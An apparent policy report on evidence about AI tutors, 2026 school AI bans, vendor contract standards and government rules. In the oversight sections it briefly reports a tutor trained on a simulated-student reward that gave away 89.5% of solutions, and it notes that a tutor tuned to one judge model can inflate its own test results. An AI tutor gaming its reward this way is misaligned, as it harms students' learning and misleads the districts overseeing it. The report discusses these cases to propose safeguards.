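*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools, where 165 students aged 13 to 15 answered maths questions on Eedi, a platform many British schools already use. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered one of three kinds of help: a hint written in advance, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

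| Share of students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The top row is a kind of practice score, since the student had just discussed that question. The bottom row is closer to an unaided test. LearnLM's lead over a written hint is about 28 points in the top row and 10 in the bottom row. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors in the bottom row is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point deficit to a 12.4-point lead.

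Tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or only tiny ones, and found five factual errors. Their most common change, 44% of the total, was to speed up or wind down the questioning before the student lost patience. One tutor described children who had found the answer, did not want to discuss it further and asked if they could go. Without the tutors, some of those students might have left, so the trial cannot show what LearnLM would achieve alone. Two companies with an interest in the outcome ran the trial, which ended within two months.

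In another arrangement, a human tutor stays in charge and receives suggestions from the model. In one trial, real-time suggestions raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and by nine among students of lower-rated tutors, according to the National Student Support Accelerator.

### Most students hardly use the tutor

All these results depend on students using the tool, and many don't outside a laboratory. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary school children in two American school districts. Some children worked alone, while others had a person beside them for encouragement. Schools set aside at least two half-hour sessions a week.

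Among children working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. Average use was 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, far below the 30 the provider recommends. The paper's abstract gives these as averages for children who used the tutor, while the results section seems to count everyone. In weeks when children logged on, they used it for about 13 and 26 minutes, which Robinson thought was probably long enough to do some good, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). But they logged on in only four or five weeks out of 14 to 31.

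A human companion added one minute a week in the first district and about four in the second. Reading scores did not improve. Children who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers already and were less likely to receive special education. Every child in the trials had access to the software, so the trials tested the value of the companion and cannot show whether the software teaches reading.

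Low use is an old problem with educational software. The National Student Support Accelerator cites a study of 181,000 students on a maths platform, of whom 5% reached the recommended half-hour a week and 41% never logged on. Vendors often report results for the few students who reach the recommended use. In the critical commentary *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer says that Khan Academy, a large non-profit provider of free lessons, saw its measured effect shrink almost to nothing when it also counted lighter users.

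The maths tutor Goblins did better in Deer Valley, Arizona, where teachers chose the problems and could assign them to particular students. Barshay reports that half of 6,000 middle schoolers solved at least two problems a week with it during 2025–26, and that these students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar students who used it less. But as with Course Signals, nobody assigned students at random, and those who practised more may have been more motivated to begin with. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

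### Khanmigo's two years in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023, and its founder, Sal Khan, predicted a revolution in learning. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the largest Khanmigo trial, which ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

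Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on the district's maths test, at a cost of about $15 per student. The estimated gain for a student who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year was 0.14. These gains are useful for struggling students, but earlier research predicts about the same from an equal amount of practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Every student in the chosen grades got both the practice and the AI tutor, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

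The message records suggest that the tutor contributed little. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the typical student ignored it on two-thirds of the days they practised, and asked it for help in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reported that many students wrote about unrelated topics or tried to talk Khanmigo into giving the answer.

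Across all the schools Khan Academy serves, only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, according to the organization's *Learning in the Open*, which does not define "engage". The rate in Tennessee was higher because the sessions were compulsory and students already had the software open. Khan told Chalkbeat that the chatbot was "a non-event" for a lot of students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

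Supervised time seems to matter more than the chatbot. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which extra support and supervision raised the use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks, far more than in any of the larger AI tutor trials.

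### Does low use push vendors towards the wrong target?

Vendors have an obvious reason to raise use of tutors that students don't open, and Khan Academy has set out to do so. On 29 January 2026 it made Khanmigo open by default shortly after an exercise page loads. It then rebuilt its classroom product so that the tutor joins in practice without waiting for a question. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan lists an "ability to drive deeper engagement" among the new version's strengths. Dashboards show administrators usage by school, class and teacher. One dean quoted in Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* uses them to find the teachers whose students log on most and ask those teachers how they do it.

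Tracking practice time is reasonable, since a child who practises for two minutes a week will learn almost nothing from any tutor. Khan Academy also tracks whether a student can solve the next problem alone, which is a much better target than minutes but still has limits. In a one-class experiment in the same Tennessee district, AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

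The trials suggest that students would use a tutor more if it gave answers more readily. Some students in Tennessee tried to get answers out of Khanmigo, and British students lost patience when a tutor asked too many questions. No published evidence shows that Khan Academy or any other school vendor has relaxed its tutor's limits for this reason, but low use adds to the pressure to do so.

### Nobody has followed heavy users in a long trial

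The randomised trials that found clear effects were short. The Turkish exam came at the end of the practice session, the Berlin study measured an hour or two of study, the Middlebury students returned after a week, and the Sierra Leone programme lasted eight weeks. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but its students barely used the tutor. Only the ALEKS records and the Chinese panel cover heavy use over years, and neither comes from an experiment.

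Harm and benefit may both take time to appear. In China the entrance-exam losses took two years to build up. A student who learns from a patient tutor might also gain confidence that would not show up on a test after eight weeks. Nobody has yet measured whether students who have had an AI tutor for several years can start an unfamiliar problem without one.

Such a trial is also getting harder to run. About 80% of the Chinese students were using AI by mid-2025, and the researchers could not have asked a comparison group to go without it for three years. New trials can still compare one tutor with another, or a tutor plus ordinary chatbots with ordinary chatbots alone. Those comparisons would help a district decide what to buy, but would no longer show what students would have learned without AI.

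## 2025 to 2026: School bans, contract standards and government rules

On 2 September 2026, eight days before the school year began, New York City announced a one-year ban on generative AI in school for students up to eighth grade. Generative AI is software that creates text, images or other content in response to instructions, so the ban covers AI tutors. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles announced a ban for students of all ages on the same day, and neither city had long-term evidence to go on.

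### What New York allows and forbids

The ban starts with 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, and applies to any software that lets a student use generative AI directly. The city also bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade. Children up to second grade may not use individual screens in class, and the city recommends daily screen limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

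Teachers in New York City's public schools may still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work. According to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, they may not use it to grade, monitor behaviour or make decisions about students such as placement, promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may provide counselling. The rule on decisions seems broad enough to cover a risk score like Wisconsin's if a school used one to choose which students to help.

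The exemptions are wide. Students with disabilities keep any technology that their individual support plans require, such as eye-tracking software that lets a student with cerebral palsy type. Students learning English keep translation tools. High schoolers in career programmes may use AI under a teacher's supervision, and the city's required computer-based reading and maths assessments continue in all grades.

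### The 38 products

Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would discontinue more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). His education adviser, Ailish Brady, named two suppliers: Amira, a reading tutor that listens to children read aloud, and the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. Amira's company said 222 city schools used it. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt replied that its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI to switch off, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

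The city did not publish the other names. Chalkbeat got the list after more than a month of requests, and it included a chatbot the Education Department had developed. Several companies said that their products did not use the kind of AI the policy prohibits and that they did not know why the city had listed them. A handful had switched off their AI features and received permission to continue, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026).

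The confusion was predictable, because officials had admitted in the summer that they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release the results of a survey on it. Teachers need to know which products contain generative AI to follow the policy, and for the first weeks of term the city would not say. Officials also did not describe any way of enforcing the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that schools and teachers would have to work out after the fact whether their software complied with the rules.

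New software now goes through more review, but the review is limited. The mayor's office promised that it would consider evidence of "instructional impact". According to the school system's page, the approval process currently checks data privacy and security. The system is still building the capacity to judge whether a product teaches well, so for now a high school tutor that gave away every answer could pass.

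### The high school pilots

High schools may apply to use one of five approved tools. The city caps the pilots at 50,000 students, about 17% of those in high school, and at five classes per school. A trained teacher must supervise, and no student may take part in more than one pilot.

| Tool | What students do with it | Expected use per student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quill | Read texts closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
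| Edia | Get step-by-step maths coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos that the teacher chooses | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications made for an assignment and look for errors and bias | 45 minutes a week, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design an AI solution to a local problem | One class period a week |

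Mamdani said that none of the five was a chatbot. That depends on the definition of a chatbot, because Edia's coaching is close to what an AI tutor does, and one of the city's criteria for choosing tools was that they teach teachers to build their own AI tools.

The time limits keep the risks small, but they also make it harder to learn anything from the pilots. The Stanford brief on tutoring linked learning gains to 90 minutes or more a week, and none of these tools is used for more than half that time. The comparison is a little unfair because these are classroom exercises, not full tutoring programmes, but if students do no better with 15 minutes of Quill a week, the city will not know whether the tool is poor or students used it too little.

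The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, promised "real monitoring built in from day one". But the school system's page describes only a "limited evaluation plan" that it is still developing, and a coalition of educators, parents and others must deliver its recommendations in April 2027. Schools volunteer for the pilots, so their students may already differ from other students. The city has capped numbers, so if too many schools apply, it could easily address this by choosing among them by lottery. It could then give students at the chosen and unchosen schools the same spring test, without AI help. Instead, it plans to review applications case by case.

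### Why the city acted

Parents had a lot to do with the New York City ban. In March 2026 Samuels issued "traffic light" guidance, which gave AI a red light for deciding grades and discipline and a green light for lesson planning. Student use got a yellow light, which called for caution without specifying what teachers could allow (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). In April protesters brought a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, Bamberger reported in the New York Daily News. Leonie Haimson, who had led the campaign against inBloom, wrote the petition and cited risks to privacy, creativity and critical thinking in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. A majority of the City Council also endorsed a pause (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*). Samuels told principals to stop buying software while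 he rewrote the rules.

The parents had asked for two years. Mamdani said a one-year policy would let the city evaluate the results and then extend or amend it.

The mayor said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That is close to right, since the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee could not isolate the tutor's effect and Google helped run the British trial of LearnLM.

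However, the best evidence of harm concerns older students, whom the policy allows to use some AI. The Turkish trial took place in high schools, and the Chinese panel began at grade 7. The Chinese students were also using AI on their homework, which a classroom rule does not cover. When reporters asked about cheating at home, Samuels said the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents.

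The ban for young children is therefore a precaution. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a 6-year-old is too young to use safely and a 16-year-old can learn to handle. That is a reasonable argument for a year's delay, particularly since companies have offered little proof that first graders need the software. But the city will learn nothing about AI from a classroom without it unless somebody compares that classroom with a similar one that has AI, and the policy creates no such pairs below ninth grade.

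### The case against bans

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the anti-poverty Robin Hood Foundation, called the ban "not the right call". He said teachers were already using such tools to give students faster feedback and to prepare lessons for parents to use at home. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026) that technology helps teachers adapt lessons for students with special needs and those learning English. New York exempts much of this, so her argument applies more to cities that copy the ban without the exemptions.

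*Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October 2026 opinion piece by former Google executive Casap, makes the most detailed argument. His example is New Mexico, whose fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the United States. In 2025 the state chose Amira for a screening test that children take three times a year from kindergarten to second grade. A child reads aloud, and the software records hesitations, wrong words and decoding errors that a teacher might miss. It flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous computer-based test had flagged 45%.

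The old test flagged 450 out of 1,000 first graders. If the true rate is about 17%, at least 280 of those warnings were false. Each false warning can take a specialist's time away from a child who needs it. Casap suspects that many of the wrongly flagged children spoke another language at home. If he is right, going back to the old test would hurt them.

But the new figure shows only that Amira flags about the right number of children. Flagging 167 children at random would match the national estimate equally well. To find out whether Amira flags the right children, the state would need specialists to assess a sample of flagged and unflagged children without knowing the software's results. Casap himself accepts that speech recognition can fail children with accents, and a good average is most likely to conceal that kind of error.

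He also argues that Amira's screener is not generative AI, and that opponents now treat all products labeled "AI" alike. Complaints from New York's listed companies give him some support. But New York's policy exempts required reading assessments, so it would probably allow a screener like New Mexico's while removing the Amira tutor.

Casap compares the backlash to the refusal of measles vaccines, as some of inBloom's defenders had done with its opponents. The comparison does not work well because the science he calls settled is about teaching reading through phonics, not about whether a particular company's software measures reading correctly. Parents in New Mexico were mostly asking about recordings of their children's voices. Los Alamos and Santa Fe paused the screener over concerns that Amira was using the recordings to train commercial products, and 35 state lawmakers wrote to ask what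 happened to them. The state now lets districts opt out. A clear contract term on recordings might have kept the screener in use.

Supporters argue that bans force companies to change their products, and Education Week (2026) reported that several experts hold this view. There is some sign of this in New York, where a few vendors removed AI features within weeks to stay in schools.

### Los Angeles and Google

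Los Angeles's moratorium covers more grades than New York's but restricts less software. It applies to students in every grade for the 2026–27 school year, and only on district-owned devices, Education Week reported. It came two years after the district switched off its own chatbot, Ed.

Even on those devices the ban was hard to apply, because Google had built AI into its search engine, and the AI can answer a student who only meant to search the web. Google is the leading supplier of educational technology to American schools. On 3 November 2026 it announced that it will switch off its AI tools for school students unless an administrator turns them on. But *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that schools that refuse the AI will also lose Google Search, and their students will see a message that search is unavailable. The change is due in January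 2027, according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*.

The first half of the announcement is what critics of school AI had wanted, since most administrators keep default settings. But the second half gives administrators a strong reason to change this default, because a school that wants its students to search the web with Google also has to accept the AI.

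Los Angeles responded in late November by blocking Google's AI features, including the summaries above search results, without a formal announcement. The move surprised parents and students, a leader of the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens LA told PBS News (*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026). The September moratorium had evidently not removed these features. The district was able to block the summaries and keep the search engine, which suggests that the two are technically separable, at least for now.

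At the start of December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google's policy. As of 2 December, neither side had backed down, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Districts could switch to another search engine, but a district with half a million students would have to switch in the middle of the school year.

### The teachers' union writes a contract

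The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union, drafted a contract standard through its National Academy for AI Instruction for districts that want to use AI but need better terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed it on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic has since adopted it too. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are also the union's partners in the $23 million academy, so the union is holding its own partners to account, but it has not simply let them write the terms. In the spring, according to Education Week, union president Randi Weingarten said the companies were slow to sign because they would have to change their products.

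The text, National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), has ten principles. They deal with training on school data, data minimisation, ownership of the data, human oversight, accountability, security, information for families, equity, control over new features, and what happens to data after a contract ends. Several of the detailed requirements match failures in earlier systems closely:

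| Requirement | Earlier failure |
| --- | --- |
| End a departing employee's access within 24 hours | A hacker entered Illuminate's databases with the login of someone who had left more than three years earlier |
| Require more than a password from staff with access to live systems | Stolen login credentials were enough to open PowerSchool's records |
| Tell the district about a suspected breach within 72 hours | Illuminate waited nearly two years to tell some districts |
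| Keep data in North America or the European Union | Ed allegedly sent prompts to servers in Japan and Australia |

The ban on training is stricter than federal privacy law. A company may not use students' or teachers' data to train or improve a model, even after removing their names, except for narrow safety purposes such as detecting threats of violence. The ban continues after the contract ends.

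The standard also forbids companion-style features that simulate friendship, foster emotional dependency or are meant "to keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires". The last phrase comes close to regulating what a tutor is optimised for, but it applies only to features that imitate a relationship, so it doesn't cover a tutor that keeps students online by giving them answers.

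A district can enforce these terms once it adds them to its own contract, which it can do without renegotiating the rest. It may then end the contract if the company fails to fix a serious breach, and it may seek damages. Families have no such remedy, as with inBloom. Only the union's academy can enforce some promises, including the guides for families and an independent study of how well the products serve different groups of students. The academy cannot expel a company that is still diligently fixing a problem, and a company can leave the standard with 60 days' notice.

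The standard covers less than its title suggests. It excludes general-purpose products such as search engines even when schools use them, so Google's signature would not settle the dispute with the company. It also seems not to cover a tutor that a start-up sells to a district, even if the tutor runs on a signatory's model, unless the start-up signs too. AllHere was that kind of company. By early December, about two dozen of the roughly 13,000 US districts had expressed interest in adding the terms to their contracts with Microsoft.

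### What parents say it leaves out

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who founded Parents for A.I. Caution, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being. She is too harsh about well-being, because the standard bans companion features and requires companies to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

She is right about learning. No clause requires a company to show that students learn more with its product, and the promised study is about fairness and accessibility. A tutor that gave every group of students the answers equally often might do well in that study.

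The strict training ban may even make learning harder to measure. Suppose Microsoft suspects that its maths tutor gives students the solution too readily when they ask for it. The standard forbids the company to use students' conversations for research or for benchmarking a model, so it could not count how often this happens, let alone train the tutor to stop. It would have to rely on simulated students, with all their faults, or recruit volunteers outside its school contracts. The company may still use anonymous technical data to improve its products, which probably includes how many sessions students start and how long they last. A vendor could then see how much students use its tutor but not whether they learn from it. Parents had good reasons to demand the ban, and a district owns the data and can run its own study, but few districts have the staff to do so.

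### Do government rules reach the tutor's target?

Microsoft presents the standard as a stopgap until lawmakers write rules for AI in schools. Some governments have begun writing them, and their rules differ in how directly they address what a tutor is optimised for.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding on admissions, assessing what level of education someone should receive, detecting cheating in tests, and evaluating what students have learned, including when the result guides their further learning. An AI tutor that estimates a student's level in fractions and then chooses their next problems would probably fall under the last of these, but a chatbot that only answers questions about fractions probably would not.

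Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, state how accurate the system is and allow a person to oversee it. They must also write technical documentation that describes what the system is designed to optimise for. No other rule discussed here covers this so directly. But the company still chooses what to optimise for, and it does not have to show the documentation to schools or parents, only to regulators. A company could meet this duty by writing that its tutor maximises practice scores. A regulator might then be able to object under the duty to manage risks, though the law was not written with poor teaching in mind.

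These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Schools cannot rely on them yet. The Act's ban on software that infers students' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI deal more directly with teaching. The first version, published in January 2025, mainly covered filtering harmful content, monitoring and data protection. A revision in January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Under the standards, a tutor should offer hints and partial steps before a full solution, and products should avoid flattery and other techniques for prolonging use. Handing over answers and prolonging use are the two behaviours that a badly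 chosen reward is most likely to produce.

The UK standards are guidance, however, and a supplier that ignores them mainly risks losing customers. They also describe how a tutor should behave but not how much students should learn. The Turkish trial found that a tutor that gives hints can avoid harm without helping students learn more than they would by practising alone.

In the United States, the 2026 state laws that come nearest to regulating how AI tutors behave concern companion chatbots. Washington State's law forbids manipulative techniques that keep minors talking or make them emotionally dependent, but it covers software that simulates a continuing human relationship, which an ordinary maths tutor does not do. New York Assembly member Robert Carroll has introduced a bill that he calls very similar to New York City's policy. If it is, it would set rules for which students may use AI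 but let companies decide what the AI is trained to do.

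## Oversight requirements that follow from these failures

A school district can demand things of an AI vendor that no law yet requires, because the vendor needs the district to sign the contract. The table lists nine such requirements, each a response to a failure since 2007. A state could also make them law, so that small districts don't have to bargain alone with large companies.

| Recorded failure | Requirement | Check | Evidence behind it |
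| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tutor rewarded only for a simulated student's success gave away 89.5% of solutions | Disclose what the tutor is built to increase | The district compares the statement with a sample of conversations | Several experiments, all with simulated students |
| Turkish students did better in practice with GPT-4 and worse on the exam | Test students without the tutor, against a comparison group | A delayed test before wide use and after major model changes | Randomised trials |
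| Ed allegedly collected a student's records when someone typed "Hello" | Use only the data each request needs, and delete stored data on time | A tester signs in as an invented family and reads the prompts | One whistleblower's account, plus several large breaches |
| School boards could not see whether PowerSchool kept its security promises | Open logs and audit reports to the district and independent researchers | A named official reads them every year | Regulators' findings in Canada and a US study of contracts |
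| An engineer who warned officials about Ed says none of them answered | Answer complaints and whistleblowers by a deadline | The school board sees every overdue case | Two cases, Ed and Illuminate |
| AllHere furloughed most of its staff within three months of Ed's launch | Check the vendor's finances and plan for its exit | Yearly accounts and a yearly shutdown rehearsal | One bankruptcy |
| South Korea launched AI textbooks nationwide without a full-term trial | Expand in stages, with a stop rule | Officials publish the rule before the first stage | Two cases, South Korea and Los Angeles |
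| Wisconsin showed risk scores to staff but not to students | Notify families and let them appeal | A person with power to change the decision replies | Several systems |
| New York defended ARIS by counting its users | Do not pay for usage | The district publishes its payment terms | Mostly inference from incentives |

The evidence is strongest for testing students without the tutor, because randomised trials have shown that practice scores can rise while learning falls behind. It is weakest for the ban on paying vendors by usage, because no recorded case shows a school vendor loosening its tutor's limits to keep students online. The financial check rests on a single bankruptcy, but it costs little.

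It is also easier to show that a failure happened than that a remedy works. Districts have seriously tried only a few of these remedies, mainly audit clauses, deletion clauses, and contracts that pay for results, and have had trouble with each one they tried.

### What the tutor is built to increase

Before the district signs a contract, the vendor should state in writing what the tutor is optimised for, including what the model was rewarded and penalised for in training and which figures the product team is trying to raise. The district sets a third target through the contract and should publish what it pays for. A vendor that rents its model from another firm should pass on whatever that firm discloses and describe its own prompts and tuning.

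Vendors can disclose a tutor's training reward briefly. Macina and colleagues set out the reward for their tutor, Eduardo, in a few lines of formulas. They also used one language model during training to judge whether the tutor had given away a solution, and a different one in the final tests. Vendors should disclose which judges they use too, because a tutor trained to satisfy one judge will look better than it is if the same judge also scores the final tests.

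Some vendors will call this a trade secret, as Infinite Campus did with the weights in Nevada's score, but a company can say that its reward counts correct answers during a session without publishing any code. An empty answer, such as "learning", is harder to deal with, so the statement should name a measure and give the latest result. Alpha, a private school that offers a two-hour AI school day, has a stated goal of "2x" learning. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reported from internal data that only 42% of Alpha's students met that goal in maths and reading. About 2,600 public school students now use Alpha's software, and their districts need to know that result as well as the goal.

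Irfan (2026) argues in *Don't Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions* that vendors should have clear written answers. If the district attaches those answers to the contract, a false one is also a breach. Districts should reject vendors that won't answer and require those whose answers prove false to repay the year's fees.

### Less data, and a date for deleting it

The vendor should list the records that the tutor fetches for each kind of question. Before launch and after each update, a tester should use an invented family's account to check the tutor's prompts against the list. If a prompt contains anything not listed, the district should cut the tutor's connection to student records until the vendor has fixed the problem.

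Stored data also need a deletion date. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) examines the agreements that 20 school boards and the provincial education ministry had with PowerSchool before the 2024 breach, which affected about 3.86 million people in Ontario. Many agreements provided for returning or deleting data on request, but few set a schedule. The stolen records went back to 1985 in Toronto and to 1965 in the Peel district, and many boards admitted that some of the data had no use once a student had left. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the stolen records included the health-plan numbers of 244,917 current and former students, which the education department had no authority to collect, according to the provincial privacy commissioner's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026).

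Deletion clauses work better when they take effect automatically. The Federal Trade Commission's final order against Illuminate requires the company to publish a schedule that explains why it collects information and when it will delete it. The company must also delete, within 90 days, any information that its contracts don't reasonably require and its customers haven't asked it to keep, Government Technology reported. Districts could copy both terms, although a district that asks to keep everything will still end up with 60 years of records. The order dates only from June 2026, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

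Student data has to be deleted before a theft, because paying a ransom afterward may not end the extortion. PowerSchool paid the ransom in about January 2025, and in May the Toronto and Peel school boards received new demands over the same data.

### Audit reports and logs

Most of the Ontario agreements required yearly checks by outside auditors. But most of the boards and the ministry had no formal system for monitoring PowerSchool, and many looked at the agreement only when a problem came up. Most inferred from statements on the company's website that its security was sound. When they asked for the 2024 audit reports at the regulator's request, PowerSchool would not hand them over until the regulator intervened. Some agreements required notice of a breach within 24 to 72 hours, but notice took ten days.

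The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC concludes investigation into school board's use of cloud-based data service* describes a similar earlier case, in which the York Region board had a sound contract for an attendance service but did not adequately oversee the vendor's security. The board was later among those affected by the PowerSchool breach.

The vendor should therefore have to act first. It should send the audit report to a named official by a fixed date, and the district should withhold the next payment until the report arrives.

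For an AI tutor, the district also needs the conversations, the prompts and the version of the model behind each reply. A random sample of 400 conversations is enough for a useful check. If teachers read them and mark whether the tutor gave away the solution, the share they find will usually be within five percentage points of the true share. Reading them takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. If the vendor had claimed a share of 5% and the teachers found 40%, the vendor would have to explain the difference.

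Independent researchers should be able to repeat the count, but someone has to remove names and private remarks from the sample first, which may take longer than reading it. The sample also shows only how the tutor behaves, not whether students learn.

### Complaints, notice and appeals

Complaints about an AI tutor should go to an office outside the department that bought it, because that department has a reason to defend its choice. The office could acknowledge each complaint within a week and answer it within 30 days. If someone reports that the software is sending out student records, the district should test that claim within days, as Los Angeles could have done with the "Hello" example. Overdue cases would go to the school board. The contract should also bar the vendor from punishing employees who report problems or using confidentiality agreements to silence them.

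These deadlines are a proposal, and no district has shown that they work. But the cases of Ed's engineer and the contractor who warned Illuminate suggest that insiders often know about problems before others do.

Families should get a notice before their child first uses an AI tutor. It should say what the tutor records, which companies receive the data, what the tutor is designed to increase and what the child will do instead if the family declines. If the software assigns a child easier work or a risk score, the family should be able to appeal to a teacher or official who can overrule it. FERPA gives schools 45 days to show parents a record, which is too slow for these appeals because a child could spend half a term on the wrong work. Two weeks would be more reasonable.

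Appeals take staff time, and a family can't really decline the tutor unless a teacher has another lesson prepared. A district that can't offer that alternative isn't ready to make the tutor part of required lessons.

### When a vendor closes

In 2024 Jeremy Roschelle of the non-profit Digital Promise estimated that only about a third of the new start-ups selling AI products to schools would survive another year, Education Week reported. That was an informed guess, but it makes AllHere's failure look less like bad luck. A vendor should show audited accounts before signing and every year afterwards. If it can't, the district can still buy its product month by month and pay nothing in advance.

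The exit plan should name the people who can switch the tutor off and those who will teach without it. The district should rehearse the plan once a year by exporting its data and running for a day without the vendor. The contract should bind anyone who buys the vendor. Punya Mishra, an education professor at Arizona State University, told Education Week that when companies change owners, "Terms of agreement suddenly vanish."

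A bankrupt vendor has little reason to honour a deletion clause. If the district holds the encryption keys to the stored records, it can destroy the keys and make those copies unreadable, even on an abandoned server. But this makes the system harder to run and doesn't protect unencrypted copies in other companies' logs.

### Paying for results

An outcomes-based contract makes part of the payment depend on what students achieve. The district names the students it wants to help, the result it wants and the test that will measure that result. A "rate card" then sets the payment for each level of results. In one contract with Duval County, Florida, an online tutoring company agreed that 40% of $1.2 million would depend on students' performance, according to FutureEd. Another company accepted a penalty if scores fell in Ector County, Texas.

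The idea was tested early, in 1970–71, when the federal Office of Economic Opportunity hired six companies to teach reading and maths in 18 school districts. About 27,000 students took part, including comparison groups. GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that students' test results had earned the companies only 33% of the maximum payment. The office then raised the payments, including about $845,000 for lost teaching time, until they had little to do with achievement.

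The auditors also found that many comparison groups had started at a different level, so they considered the experiment inconclusive. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973) tried to correct for this in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting* and still found that the companies could not deliver the large gains they had claimed. A similar project in Texarkana, Arkansas, had looked successful until the company was found to be "teaching to the tests". A vendor should therefore never write or see the test that decides its pay, and the contract should specify in advance which reasons for poor results are acceptable.

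The approach has since returned. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) counts 46 contracts worth $28 million, with 42% of the money dependent on results. Students reached 56% of the contracted outcomes, and vendors earned 70% of the money at stake. The center promotes these contracts, and its figures don't show what students would have achieved without the programs. If a contract pays $500 for each student who reaches a reading goal, and 56 out of 100 do, the district pays $28,000. If 50 of those students would have reached the goal without the program, the district has paid nearly $4,700 for each of the six extra successes.

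The first independent evaluation did use comparison groups. Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation WestEd, studied eight districts for the center. Like Perdomo and colleagues in Wisconsin, they compared students on either side of the cut-off for help. FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?* explains that only four of ten programmes could be tested this way, partly because schools had filled spare places with students who weren't supposed to get help. Three of the four produced gains. The largest reported gain came from AI reading software in one district, where the share of proficient second graders rose by 28 percentage points but older students made no similar gains (Klein, 2026, *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?*).

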